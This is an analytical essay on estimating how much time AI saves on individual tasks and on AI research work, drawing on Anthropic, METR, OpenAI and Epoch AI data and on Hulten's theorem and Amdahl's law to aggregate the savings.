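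A teacher can ask for a set of lesson plans and skim them in eleven minutes, but will probably need longer to get them ready for a class. The prompt tells Claude to include relevant work outside the conversation, but Claude's estimate of that work is only a guess. If the teacher spends another hour correcting the plans, the total is 71 minutes and the speed-up drops to 3.8. If the teacher could also have written the plans alone in half the estimated time, the speed-up drops to 1.9.

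Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates might overstate the gains because it can't account for later checking and correction. It also notes that the estimates could understate them, because the comparison leaves out the time it takes to hire a professional and explain the job.

Across all the conversations, Claude estimated that tasks would take 1.4 hours on average without AI and that AI cut the time by about 80%, a speed-up of 5. The savings varied widely:

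| Kind of task | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Developing a curriculum | 96% |
| Compiling information from reports | 95% |
| Writing invoices, memos and other documents | 87% |
| Interpreting financial data | 80% |
| Dealing with hardware problems | 56% |
| Checking diagnostic images | 20% |

Anthropic suggests that the saving on diagnostic images is small because experts already check them quickly. Compiling reports involves a lot of reading, which AI does much faster than people.

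Most of these savings are larger than those in the randomised trials that Anthropic cites, where the largest saving was 56% and AI sometimes made people slower. Anthropic offers two possible explanations: the trials included work that its own method misses, and they tested older models.

### How accurate the estimates are

Anthropic first checked whether Claude's estimates stay consistent when the question is reworded, though consistent estimates can still be wrong. It varied the description of the imagined worker, for example from an "employee with appropriate skills" to a "skilled professional", and compared the estimates for 1,800 conversations. The correlations between versions were 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of how well AI agents predict their own running time, found that replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed two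 models' estimates by only about 3%.

A better test is to compare estimates with recorded times. Anthropic took 1,000 jobs from Jira, a program software teams use to track their work. The developers had estimated how long each job would take and later logged the actual time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each job's title and description.

| Who estimated | Correlation of ranks | Correlation of logarithms |
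|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, after seeing ten jobs with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude was almost as good as the developers at ranking jobs from short to long, though it knew much less about the jobs. It was worse at judging how much longer one job would take than another. It tended to overestimate the time for short jobs and underestimate it for long ones, and overall it overestimated more often. If the same happens with conversations, the estimated savings are too high for short tasks and may be too low for long ones.

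*Think Fast* (2026) compared models' time estimates with 1,075 human times from 20 benchmarks. The best of several prompts, which included examples, gave estimates that were off by a factor of about 1.7 on average. Suppose AI appears to save 80% of the time on a task. If the estimate of how long a person would take without AI is 1.7 times too long, the true saving is 66%, and if it is 1.7 times too short, the true saving is 88%. The task would then be 2.9 or 8.5 times faster with AI, instead of 5 times. As with METR's task times, averaging over many conversations reduces random errors but not an error that all the estimates share.

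Human experts also misjudge how long work takes. A finance professional estimated that the tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI on financial modelling, would take 12.5 hours on average, but analysts needed more than 18. The estimate assumed someone working efficiently in a familiar way, while the analysts also had to follow a detailed marking scheme. Much of the difference may come from this mismatch, which is also a risk when Claude estimates how long a competent professional would take.

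None of these tests covers the other estimate in the calculation, the time people spend with AI. Anthropic has Claude infer this time from the conversation and reports no comparison with recorded times.

### An outside check with another company's model

A model might be biased in favour of its own maker's product. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the analysis of METR staff's work with Claude Code mentioned earlier, used the same ratio as Anthropic but had OpenAI's GPT-5 estimate the human-alone time. GPT-5 read shortened transcripts that kept the changes to the code. METR instructed it to give no credit for work that the user rejected or abandoned, or for time spent setting up agents.

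METR also measured the time people spent working with AI more directly. It divided each day into ten-minute periods and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. Each period counted only once, even if the person was supervising three agents at the same time, which avoids the double counting that affected METR's second trial. But the method misses long stretches without typing, such as half an hour spent reading the AI's code.

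Staff members provided 34 estimates to compare with GPT-5's. The two usually agreed to within a factor of 2 or 3, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. That is higher than any correlation in the Jira test, but it measures agreement with people's estimates rather than with recorded times. GPT-5's estimates were higher than the staff's in most cases. GPT-5 comes from a competing company and also tended to overestimate the work Claude had saved, so a model's bias toward its own maker can't fully explain the overestimates.

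One likely reason is that a transcript often doesn't show whether the work was any good. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it had no way to detect when someone started a new session to retry a failed job. People also mostly do work they specialise in, so they would have finished it sooner than the "experienced software engineer" whose time GPT-5 had to estimate.

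The estimated speed-ups for the seven staff members ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR asked several of them how much faster Claude Code had made their work that day, and all their answers were lower than the estimates. The true speed-ups may be lower still, because METR's randomised trial found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Task length, success and skill

The January edition of the Index added several measures, all based on Claude's answers to questions about each conversation. Besides the two time estimates, Claude judges whether the AI completed the task, how much freedom it had to make decisions, and whether the user could have done the work without AI. It also estimates how many years of education someone would need to understand the user's prompt, as a rough measure of skill. The researchers compared the new measures with human ratings on a small set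 of transcripts and call them "directionally accurate" rather than exact.

The edition covers Claude.ai and the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Each API record contains a single request and response, even if they are part of a longer exchange.

| Average in November 2025 | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Human-alone time | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Time with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
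| Tasks completed successfully | 67% | 49% |
| Share of use that is for work | 46% | 74% |

The 3.1 hours for Claude.ai is more than double the 1.4 hours in the earlier study. The main reason is probably that the earlier study used the median for each O*NET task, which gives little weight to unusually long jobs. Anthropic collected both samples in the autumn of 2025, and people's tasks can't have doubled in length in that time.

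Ignoring failed tasks, the figures for Claude.ai imply a speed-up of 12.4, from 186 minutes to 15. A third of the tasks failed, however. If a professional had to redo those from scratch, the labour required would be 15 + 0.33 × 186, or about 76 minutes, and the speed-up would be only 2.4. This assumes that the user notices every failure and that long tasks fail as often as short ones.

Anthropic makes a milder correction when it converts time savings into national productivity growth. It multiplies the logarithm of each speed-up by the success rate, which in this example would reduce 12.4 to 5.4. Anthropic argues that a task may consist of several parts, and people can use AI only for those where it works. That seems reasonable if people know in advance which parts those are, but if they have to find out by trying, they also spend time on the failures.

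Claude appears to save more time on harder tasks but to fail at them slightly more often. The average speed-up was 9 times for conversations with high-school-level prompts and 12 times for those with college-level prompts. The success rate was 70% for tasks that need less than a high-school education and 66% for college-level tasks.

The success rate also falls as tasks get longer. In the API data, it dropped from about 60% for tasks of less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. A straight line fitted to the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declined more slowly, and extending the trend puts the 50% point at about 19 hours.

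By comparison, METR's 50% time horizon for Sonnet 4.5, a Claude model from the same period, was about 2 hours. Chat users can break a job into steps and correct mistakes along the way, so their success rate doesn't measure what the model can do on its own. They also choose which tasks to bring. For both reasons, the difference doesn't mean that the model could do much longer jobs on Claude.ai than in METR's tests.

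### Why success may not rise as models improve

Anthropic warns that better models might not raise the success rate in its data, because users may respond by bringing harder tasks. Suppose a company has 100 five-hour jobs and AI could complete 40 of them. Its staff try AI on 50 jobs, including 30 that it can do, so the observed success rate is 60%. A year later, AI could complete 60 of the 100 jobs, and the staff try it on 80, including 48 that it can do. The observed success rate is still 60%, although the number of jobs AI can do has risen by half.

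New users can also hide progress. Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, between November 2025 and February 2026, but the average time a person would need to do Claude.ai tasks without AI fell by about 2 minutes over that period, according to the March edition of the Index (Anthropic (2026)). The share of personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Questions about sport or the weather became more common, while some programming work moved to the API.

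In the February data, conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed if the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The difference was about 3 points among people who brought the same kind of task, and 4 points after also adjusting for the model, country and purpose of use. People may get better at using Claude with experience, but those who got poor results may also have stopped using it and so would not appear in the sample.

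The latest edition, from June 2026, also reports differences between products. Anthropic (2026) rates how much freedom the AI has on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the same kind of work in Claude Code. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork but only one human prompt in Claude Code. If people move from chat or Cowork to Claude Code, they could spend much less time typing even if the underlying model stays the same.

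Long sessions with agents also make it harder to tell how much human time a task took. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the share of interactive AI sessions at Anthropic spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. Counting only the sessions that produce a finished result would miss this work.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

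A large saving on a task doesn't always free up working time. In a survey cited by METR, Anthropic staff said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. If someone uses AI for two hours to do work that would have taken ten hours by hand, the apparent saving is eight hours. But if 27% of those ten hours is work the person would never have done without AI, they would have worked only 7.3 hours, so AI saved 5.3 hours.

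The share of work that would not have been done without AI can be higher for individuals. METR examined eight pull requests by one staff member and found that such work made up about 47% of the estimated time a human would have needed to do everything alone. Some of this work may still be valuable, such as a tool that helps the whole team, but the hours it would have taken by hand don't measure that value.

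Similarly, a beginner may use Claude to build a website that would have taken a professional ten hours. If the beginner could not have built it alone and would not have hired anyone, no labour has been saved. In the January data, Claude judged that users could have completed 82% of software development requests themselves. For the other 18%, the human-alone time is how long a professional would have taken, though the user might never have hired one.

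Conversations also leave out the part of the day when people don't use AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours programming with AI, at a speed-up of 4, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken 20 hours (16 + 4), so the speed-up for the whole day is 2.5.

### Whose work the conversations represent

Claude's users differ from the general workforce. In a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users in Anthropic's June edition, about 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of employees in the United States, and only 12% were women. The survey found that 86% said AI had made them faster, but it didn't measure by how much. People who found AI useless probably wouldn't have used it often enough to be included.

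Even within one profession, a task's share of conversations can differ from its share of working time. In a November 2026 study of how researchers use Claude, data analysis made up 33.7% of their sessions overall and 48.1% of those in Claude Code. Anthropic estimated that this work took up only 27.6% of the researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Weighting the average time saving by sessions would therefore give data analysis too much influence.

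Better weights would not correct errors in the estimated times. METR suggests applying the transcript method to participants in a randomised trial and comparing the estimated speed-up with the measured one. If the estimate were, say, twice the measured figure in several such trials, researchers could correct the estimates from ordinary conversations, at least for similar work.

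## AI laboratories' records of their own research tasks

Researchers at AI companies also hand work to AI agents, and their employer can often find out the outcome, such as whether the code ran or somebody had to redo the job. A chat conversation usually ends before that is clear. This work matters more than most for forecasting transformative AI, because AI that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors. OpenAI calls this recursive self-improvement and thinks companies should have to track their progress toward it publicly. It published figures from its own research organisation on 6 September 2026 and an update on 18 November.

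### How OpenAI scores tasks from its logs

OpenAI uses what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that examines records of researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier identifies what the researcher asked for, estimates how long a person would take to do it alone, and looks for evidence of whether the coding agent succeeded. OpenAI uses the time estimate to measure the task's difficulty and assign it to a band, such as two to four hours.

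Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a program that loads training data keeps stalling, and the classifier estimates that a person would need three hours. The task counts as a success if the program then runs without stalling, and as a failure if the researcher gives up on the agent and repairs the program by hand. If the log ends with a proposed repair that nobody tries, the outcome is uncertain, and OpenAI leaves the task out.

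Leaving out unclear cases can change the success rate considerably. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. The unclear cases probably also differ from the clear ones. It is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether a suggested experiment was a good idea, and AI models are trained more on work that a computer can check. The published rates may therefore be too high for research as a whole.

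Nobody timed a person doing the same tasks, so the estimates of human time have the same weakness as Claude's estimates for chat conversations. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says success rates are complex to develop and validate. It uses the word "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

### Success by length and kind of task

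OpenAI's November update gives these success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human-alone time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that success here means the agent finished without human intervention. This standard is strict, since in the September report more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

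An agent that needs a little help can still save a lot of labour. Suppose a six-hour task requires 15 minutes of instructing and checking. If people redo every task the agent can't finish alone, then at the October success rate of 35% they spend an average of 0.25 + 0.65 × 6, or 4.15 hours, per task, a speed-up of 1.4. If the agent instead finishes 35 of 100 such tasks alone and another 35 with half an hour of help each, people redo only the remaining 30. The average falls to 2.2 hours and the speed-up rises to 2.7, although the autonomous success rate is still 35%.

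Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's update and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about it, give these rates:

| Kind of work | Autonomous success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
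| Writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models) | 25% |

Broader categories hide some of this variation. Between August and October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of infrastructure-building tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

The high score for monitoring is hard to convert into hours. A person watching an eight-hour training run might check the charts for five minutes each hour, or 40 minutes in total. If the classifier counted all eight hours, it would overstate the labour that an agent saves. OpenAI's bands rightly use estimated human effort, but somebody who watches a run while doing other work leaves little evidence of how much effort the watching takes.

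Some evidence about technical questions comes from outside the logs. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions so that it could improve other systems. Posts in one of the company's main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. These declines suggest that agents saved some of the hours colleagues used to spend answering questions, although OpenAI doesn't say how many.

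### When people delegate different tasks

OpenAI's success rates can rise even if its models stay the same, because researchers decide which tasks to delegate. Suppose agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-code tasks. If researchers delegate 10 monitoring tasks and 90 inference-code tasks one month, the agents succeed on 30% overall. If they later delegate 50 of each, the success rate is 52%.

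OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by kind of work and found that code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. All kinds had grown by August, but the increases in technical help and in monitoring runs stood out. Agents succeed most often at these two kinds of work, so the shift may have raised their overall success rate. The effect on the rate for tasks that take a person two to four hours depends on how many of the technical help and monitoring tasks are that long.

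People may also have delegated harder work as the agents improved, which would hide progress. OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend among customers, using an automated pipeline to analyse how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Sorting tasks by length removes part of the effect of this shift to harder work, but a three-hour task from October may still be harder for AI than one from March.

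Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI could estimate the size of that part by calculating each month's success rate with March's mix of tasks, as a price index uses a fixed basket of goods. In the example above, the rate would then stay at 30%. A stronger test would be to save March's requests, with copies of the code as it was then, and give them to both the old and new models.

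### Agent-workdays and spending

Other figures in the reports measure how much AI the researchers use. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. The ratio measures running time, though it may sound like additional researchers, as Jungco (2026) observes in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent that spends eight hours repeating the same failed repair adds one agent-workday, and three agents that try to fix the same fault for eight hours add three. If a better model does the same job in half the time, the number of agent-workdays falls.

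In October, agents ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. That is about 46 hours a day, or nearly two agents running around the clock for each researcher. Infobae specifies that these are calendar days, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.1 for August. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day equals about 8 per workday.

Spending has risen just as fast:

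| Daily use per researcher, at list prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

These are the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own costs. At the $150 an hour METR used for the speedrun, eight hours of a researcher's time would cost $1,200, and the median for October is twice that. But a company can spend more because its agents have become more useful, because they try more things that fail, or because it has switched to a more expensive model.

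In its November update, OpenAI classifies coding agents as an input to research, alongside data, human labour and computing, and improvements in its models as the output. Johnston and colleagues mix the two when they describe "output" as growing rapidly at OpenAI because the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025. Counting tokens has the same weakness as counting lines of code, since a longer answer isn't necessarily worth more.

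Counting experiments comes closer to measuring research results. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the data began in January 2025. Researchers used agents more over that period, but OpenAI also had much more computing power, so its records don't show how much of the increase came from agents.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this would mean that six people with agents are worth ten without them, which makes each person worth 1.67 times as much. When asked separately about computing power, they said they would give up 30% of their team's share. These answers show that staff value the agents highly, but METR's trial found that programmers can believe AI speeds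 them up when it slows them down.

### Google's chart and Ramez Naam's comparison

Google DeepMind included a similar chart of success by task length in its publications on Gemini 4 Argon, a model announced on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved.

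Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used both companies' data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. For each company, he estimated an 80% horizon and compared it with the one that the models' benchmark scores would predict:

| Company | 80% horizon on real work | Prediction divided by real horizon | Implied prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 | about 6 hours |
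| OpenAI, adjusted | about 16 minutes | 33 | about 9 hours |

Naam's prediction comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among models that METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. Naam extended this relationship to newer models, so his 33-fold and 41-fold gaps depend on whether it still holds. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is still 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, although the companies' staff were using different models.

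Naam finds an even larger gap, of more than a hundredfold, with the original version of *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025. He acknowledges that its authors expected shorter horizons on real work than on benchmarks and have since revised their forecasts. His comparison includes little or no data from Anthropic, which he criticises for releasing less detail than OpenAI.

Some tasks in the companies' records may be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Naam therefore raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and says this does not change his overall conclusions. A rough calculation supports him. METR's formula needs only two points, so it can convert the success rates in OpenAI's two bands into horizons, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths. For October, the unadjusted 80% horizon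 is about 16 minutes. If 10% of the requests were impossible, agents would have succeeded on 51% and 39% of the feasible ones, and the horizon would rise to about 26 minutes. The predicted horizon of 9 hours would still be about 20 times as long.

It matters more whose time the estimates refer to. METR's horizons use the time of a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field might take a tenth as long. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an OpenAI researcher would take in familiar code, a tenfold correction reduces the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold. If it estimates a generally skilled person's time, the gap remains 33-fold. OpenAI's September report doesn't specify which, referring only to the time "a human" would take. Naam correctly points out that a tenfold difference can't explain the whole gap, but it could explain most of it.

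Success also means different things on benchmarks and in OpenAI's records. Nobody can interrupt an agent during a benchmark task, but a researcher at OpenAI may step in because the agent is stuck or because she has changed her mind about what she wants. Either way, the agent hasn't finished without intervention. This would shorten the horizon on real work even if the agent were equally capable in both settings. Goals do change in the middle of a job, which is part of what Naam means when he calls real work messy.

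Researchers' choices about which tasks to give AI could bias the estimate in either direction. If they keep the jobs they expect AI to fail, the horizon on all research tasks is even shorter than Naam estimates. But if they do easy ten-minute jobs themselves because writing a request would take nearly as long, the short tasks in the logs will be unusually awkward, and the measured 80% horizon will be too short.

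### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The same rough calculation from the two bands shows why the choice of 80% matters so much:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
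| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew at a rate fairly close to METR's latest estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew at all. This happened because success rose more on the longer tasks, relative to its starting level, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. On a flatter curve, tasks have to be much shorter for an agent's success rate to rise from 50% to 80%.

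The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they describe tasks of about 15 minutes, while both bands start at two hours or more. Errors in the classifier's time estimates would also flatten the curve, as would a mix of very different tasks. If agents nearly always succeed at monitoring and usually fail at inference code, regardless of task length, shortening the tasks does little to raise the average success rate. In that case, it would be better to forecast each kind of work separately.

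A 33-fold difference is about five doublings. The horizon on real work would reach today's benchmark prediction in a year and a half if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in about eight years if it doubled every 19 months. Naam's comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean an agent can reliably do research tasks of that length. His evidence that real work is falling further behind is weaker, because it depends on the 80% threshold and on a few months in which researchers were changing what they delegated.

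### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Following each kind of work separately requires a list of what AI researchers do. O*NET is too coarse for this. Its closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task under that heading is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories:

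| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training, evaluation, hardware and serving |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

The list divides each category into specific tasks. The "run" category, for example, includes monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping the service reliable for users. Epoch AI split a task in two when it thought AI might automate the parts at very different times. It also made finer distinctions where a task requires research judgement, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire that judgement.

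Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. The table illustrates the ratings with an invented task, keeping a week-long training run healthy, which takes staff 20 hours without AI. The hours in the last column are also invented.

| Rating | Who does the work | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0: not used | A researcher watches the charts, finds faults and restarts the run. | 20 |
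| 1: marginal | The researcher occasionally asks AI what an error message means. | 19 |
| 2: assists | AI writes a program that flags unusual readings. The researcher checks each one and decides what is wrong. | 14 |
| 3: collaborates | AI investigates the flagged readings and writes repairs as the researcher directs. The researcher chooses a repair and restarts the run. | 8 |
| 4: leads | The researcher asks AI to keep the run healthy. AI watches it, finds faults and prepares repairs, and the researcher supervises and approves them. | 3 |
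| 5: autonomous | AI does all of this and sends a report at the end of the week. | 0.5 |

In this example, going from 0 to 1 saves one hour, while going from 2 to 3 saves six. The ratings put the stages in order but don't measure labour, so their average can mislead. Two such tasks both rated 2 take 28 hours in total. If one is rated 4 and the other 0, the average is also 2, but the total is 23 hours.

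A success rate doesn't translate directly into a rating. OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks without help, but if researchers can't tell in advance which runs will be in the other 21%, someone has to remain available for all of them. That seems closer to a rating of 4 than 5.

Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective and hopes that others will develop better ones. A trend in the average would also depend on how much each task matters, since a task that AI can't do may hold up the others. The list could also become outdated, because AI systems that share information directly may not need memos that summarise results, and they might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

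### Who has the ideas

OpenAI has used Epoch AI's categories to sort its agents' work. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. This share is weak evidence about who makes the plans, because cancelling a project may take one sentence while a program takes thousands of lines. For its November update, OpenAI also asked researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from.

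The researchers responsible for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all the ideas they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the update, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

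These accounts cover a few people and two models, and researchers may give themselves too much credit or forget where an idea came from. But they describe a change that success rates would not show. In the second pre-training case, neither the person nor the AI produced a working idea alone, so crediting the task to either one would be arbitrary. Many of the researchers still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising ideas, though one had no confidence that this advantage would last.

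### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a single figure for the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, with Claude working under human supervision. Epoch AI also uses the term "leads", for a rating of 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

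OpenAI's success rates count only tasks that people give to agents, so they measure something different from the index. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and the agents succeeded on 46% of those, agents would complete 23% of all tasks of that length. If the researchers then delegated every task and the success rate fell to 30%, agents would complete 30% of all the tasks, a larger share than before.

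An index with a threshold can also rise suddenly when the underlying change is gradual. Suppose that in February Claude did slightly less than half of the work on 26 of 100 equally long tasks, and that by August it did slightly more than half. If "leads" meant doing most of the work, the index would jump from zero to 26%, although human labour had hardly changed. The same jump could also mean that Claude had taken over tasks it had never helped with. Publishing the share of work at every level, not only the level at which Claude leads, would show which had happened.

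If the 26% share refers to the hours people would have needed without AI, and supervision takes a fifth of those hours, Anthropic still needs 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 79%, of the original labour. This is a reduction of about 21%, not 26%, and a speed-up of about 1.26 times. The true speed-up is probably higher, because Claude may also save time on tasks it doesn't lead.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. A model may rate its maker's products too highly, although METR's comparison with GPT-5 showed that a competitor's model can also overestimate Claude's contribution. If Anthropic had used a more generous model to rate the August work than the February work, the index would rise even if Claude's role had stayed the same. Using one model for both months would prevent this, and people who know the projects could check a sample without seeing which month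 each task came from.

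## From single tasks to overall progress

Estimating how much faster research as a whole is going requires a rule for combining the time saved on individual tasks, and the same savings can imply a modest gain or a huge one depending on the rule. Knowing that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research work is therefore not enough to work out the overall speedup.

### Adding up small savings

The simplest rule comes from the economist Charles Hulten, who showed in 1978 that a small improvement in one part of an economy raises total productivity by the size of the improvement multiplied by that part's weight in the economy. For a task, the weight is its share of costs. If invoicing makes up 2% of all costs and becomes 10% more efficient, the whole economy becomes about 0.2% more productive. In symbols,

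Δ ln(*A*) = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ × Δ ln(*a*ᵢ)

where *A* is total productivity, *a*ᵢ is the productivity of task *i*, and *c*ᵢ is that task's share of costs. The theorem assumes competitive markets, in which the price of a little more of something matches what it is worth to the buyer.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work people do, and that using it would be profitable for about 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments with early AI tools suggested an average labour saving of 27% on such tasks, which is about 14.4% of their total cost once capital is included. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. Because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, Acemoglu thought even this was too high and lowered it to 0.53%.

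Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude conversations also used Hulten's theorem, but estimated that existing AI models could raise US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. If labour accounts for 60% of costs, that is about 1.1 points a year in Acemoglu's measure, or 11% over ten years, which is about sixteen times his estimate. A rough breakdown shows where the difference comes from. The share of labour affected in the last column is inferred by assuming that AI makes every affected task five times as fast, the average in Anthropic's study.

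| | Acemoglu | Anthropic, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labour affected | 4.6% | 11% |
| Saving on each task, as entered in the formula | 0.27 | 1.61 |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 11% |

The share of labour differs by a factor of about 2.4 and the saving per task by a factor of 6. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how much time AI saves on a task, and Anthropic's figure for that is Claude's own estimate. When Anthropic later allowed for failed tasks, its overall estimate fell from 1.8 points to roughly one.

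The 1.61 in the table is the natural logarithm of 5. A fivefold speed-up saves 80% of the hours, so entering 0.8 instead would halve Anthropic's result. Using the logarithm assumes that people buy more of a task as it gets cheaper, so that its share of spending stays the same. The two methods give similar results for small savings but very different results for large ones. Suppose AI makes a task that takes up 1% of all work a million times faster. Total productivity rises by 15% with the logarithm, but by only 1% if people want no more of the task than before, because the task was only 1% of the work.

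In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed that Hulten's approximation can be very inaccurate for large changes when the parts of an economy can't easily replace one another.

### When the rest of the work holds everything up

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up part of it. If that part is a share *s* of the hours and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the project now takes 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of its former time, so

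overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to show why adding processors to a computer eventually stops helping. The table applies the law to AI that makes part of the work 12 times as fast and to AI that makes the same part instantaneous.

| Share of the work affected | Overall, if 12 times as fast | Overall, if instantaneous |
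|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 55% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 20 |
| 100% | 12 | unlimited |

In the first two rows, making AI infinitely fast adds almost nothing. Extending it to more of the work would help far more.

The formula assumes that every part of the work is needed in a fixed amount, while Anthropic's logarithms assume that cheap work can partly make up for a shortage of expensive work. A more general formula covers both cases:

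overall speed-up = [1 − *s* + *s* × *k*^(*σ* − 1)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

Here *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At *σ* = 0 this is the bottleneck formula, and as *σ* approaches 1 it becomes *k*^*s*, the logarithmic rule. With a 12-fold speed-up on 55% of the work, the overall gain is 2.0 when *σ* is 0, 2.7 when it is 0.5, and 3.9 when it is close to 1. So a forecaster who measured every task perfectly but didn't know *σ* could still be off by a factor of two.

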